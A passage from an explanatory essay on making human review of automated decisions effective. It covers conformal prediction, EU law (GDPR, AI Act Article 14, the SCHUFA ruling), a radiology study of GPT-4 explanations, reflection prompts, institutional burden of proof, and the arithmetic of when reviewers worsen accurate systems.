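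Sending reviewers fewer cases gives them more time for each one. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a program returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Its designers can guarantee that the set will contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks this makes the final decisions more accurate. If 900 of 1,000 cases produce a single answer, the reviewer has ten times as long for each of the other 100. But up to 50 of the 1,000 sets may leave out the right answer. If such a set contains a single wrong answer, nobody reviews it, and if it contains several, the reviewer can't choose the right one.

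Reviewers also need to be held accountable for the right part of the job. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation errors in the study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but Jovchevski and colleagues point out that holding people accountable for a different part, a tracking task, did not help.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that the GDPR's wording makes the restriction depend on whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 focuses on whether the oversight works. A supervisor who watches a system and can stop it may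 therefore protect people better than a clerk who approves every output.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. A separate article provides a stronger safeguard by requiring organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

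When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. According to the text in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), national or EU law can waive this rule for police, immigration, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate, even though mistakes by these authorities can put the wrong person in jail. The second check would also help less if both people only compared faces. If each wrongly confirmed 30% of lookalikes and their errors were independent, both would wrongly confirm only 9%. But the same resemblance is likely to mislead both people, so the figure could be close to 30%.

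The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied these requirements to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU Court of Justice had meanwhile made the GDPR's rule harder to avoid. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, known in the case only as OQ, after the credit-scoring company SCHUFA reported a poor score.

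The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and some general information but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made any decision. The court closed this accountability sink by considering what determined the outcome instead of who formally approved it.

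The court went further in February 2025, in a case against the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither Eric Loomis nor the judges who heard his appeal learned how COMPAS weighed his record.

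### When an explanation helps someone check

A right to an explanation is useful only if the explanation helps people find mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats.

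| Advice shown | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

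The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was too large to put down to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists to recognise the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since the model was right on 16 cases when it wrote out its steps and on 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left out cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The model made only four errors in the step-by-step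 format, so the study provides little evidence about how people handle them.

The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors normally reason by comparing possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. Other systems that offer people a set of answers may have the same effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues, however, cite research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about explanations that accompany medical AI.

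These results make sense if an explanation helps only when it contains a claim the person can check against something else. A radiologist who reads that a mass has a calcified rim can look for the rim on the scan. Someone trying to remember the colour of a football uniform in a film can't check a chatbot's confident account without watching the film. At Dalmellington, a list of transactions showing the same £8,000 delivery four times was a better explanation of the shortfall than any description of how Horizon worked.

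By this standard, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the program reached its answer. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without knowing how an AI system found it. But a plausible explanation that people can't check gives them another reason to believe the answer without helping them test it.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

Even a checkable explanation doesn't help if nobody reads it, so some designers deliberately slow people down. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "reflection machines", programs that display questions for the user to answer before acting on an output. A doctor might have to say what else could explain the symptoms, or which fact about the patient the output may not account for. The program doesn't give its own answer, so the doctor has less to defer to.

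They also describe "defeaters", which show the user evidence against the output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, for example by warning that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion. If the system recommends diagnosis A, the defeater might show laboratory results that fit diagnosis B better. At Jacksonville Beach, a rebutting defeater could have shown Robert Dillon's address, more than 300 miles away, beside the 93% match.

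Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these tools without testing them, but researchers have tested simpler versions. In *To Trust or to Think*, a study of 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared designs that forced people to think with designs that explained the AI's suggestion. The first kind made people decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff who can choose their own software may avoid the most effective version.

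Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 200 cases takes a reviewer 100 minutes a day. If the system is wrong on 5% of the cases and the pause helps the reviewer correct a fifth of those errors, it prevents two mistakes a day, at 50 minutes each. That is little time to spend preventing a mistaken cancer diagnosis, but a lot to spend preventing a payroll error. Pausing only on doubtful cases takes less time, but the system then has to identify them. In an emergency there may be no time to pause at all.

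Prompts can also become routine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may answer them without thinking, and may ignore all defeaters if there are too many. They suggest varying the questions and responding to what the user writes, but that takes even more time.

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may resist good advice as well as bad. Liu and colleagues describe a training method in which junior doctors state their own reasoning before they see the AI's, which should protect them from wrong advice and preserve their skills. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and hardly helped when they saw them afterwards.

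### Making the institution prove its output

All of these measures require more of the person who receives an output, when the institution that relies on it could be required to do more instead. Green would have a government agency justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool improves people's decisions and that any planned human review works. The agency would have to publish the justification and obtain public approval. If it couldn't show that the review worked, it couldn't use the review to excuse the tool's faults.

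Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes something similar for American courts. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo would have agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited the system against set standards, and a large enough change to the model would require a new official process.

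The cases in earlier sections suggest that this would do more than telling individuals to be careful. Loomis's background report included a warning against using his scores to decide on prison, and the judge cited them anyway. Police in Jacksonville Beach had a written rule that a face match was only a lead. People became more vigilant when they received pay and feedback for catching a chatbot's errors, but an institution has to provide the pay and feedback. Sub-postmasters were vigilant for years but could not prove their case until a court ordered the Post Office to hand over the error logs.

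These cases are not a controlled comparison, and one of them supports the opposite conclusion. Section 69 put the burden of proof on prosecutors, but a routine statement could satisfy it, and a burden of proof is only as good as the test for meeting it. Dressel and Farid's study was a real test of COMPAS because they compared its predictions with what defendants later did and had no stake in a good result.

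Testing a system once can also take much less time than having reviewers check every decision. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, spending ten extra minutes on each would take nearly 17,000 hours. Examining 2,000 past decisions for an hour each would take 2,000 hours and produce an error rate that every reviewer could use. That rate wouldn't show which of next year's decisions were wrong, so people would still need a way to challenge decisions about them.

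Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people need a "credible second look", meaning a challenge they can realistically bring, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that corrects the rule as well as the individual result. Most appeals lack such a remedy. For example, an insurer can pay every patient who wins an appeal without changing the process that produced the denials.

Reversal rates can't show how many denials were wrong, but a regulator could estimate this by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials, whether or not the patients had complained. Patients would not have to fill in any forms. With 100 cases, the estimate would usually fall within about eight percentage points of the truth, which is precise enough to distinguish an insurer that is wrong in 20% of its denials from one that is wrong in 90%.

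Keeping proof of how decisions were made also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organisations keep to make their algorithms accountable. They found tensions between what organisations wanted to record and what outside bodies wanted recorded, and evidence that some employees resisted the new practices. Logs that show how a system reached a decision may also show what each employee did throughout the day. An employer can use them to find a faulty program or to discipline the clerk who used it, and the second use would recreate the moral crumple zone.

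### When people overrule a better machine

Every safeguard that makes people readier to reject wrong outputs may also make them reject correct ones. Let *r* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *s* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *t* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *r*) × *s* > *r* × *t*.

For a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors, the limits are as follows.

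| Machine's accuracy | Correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who would be a great help with a mediocre system can therefore make an excellent one worse, without becoming any less skilled.

Something like this happened in the radiology study. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its reasoning. That group rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses and only 6% to 9% of its correct ones, but noticing that a diagnosis is wrong is easier than finding the right one. Since the group scored below the model's 80%, the radiologists must have replaced fewer than 37% of the model's wrong diagnoses with correct ones.

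The study used 20 written cases and didn't measure harm to patients, so it doesn't show that hospitals should remove the radiologists. It suggests, though, that a reviewer who doubts an output should often be able to order another test or ask a colleague, rather than having to choose between the machine's answer and their own.

The inequality also weighs all mistakes equally. If leaving an error in place does 20 times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, the limit for a 99% accurate system rises from 0.5% to about 10%. Investigating a correct face match further usually delays police by only a day, while acting on a false match can put the wrong person in jail for months. But a payroll office that holds up correct payments to look for rare, small errors may do more harm than the errors would.
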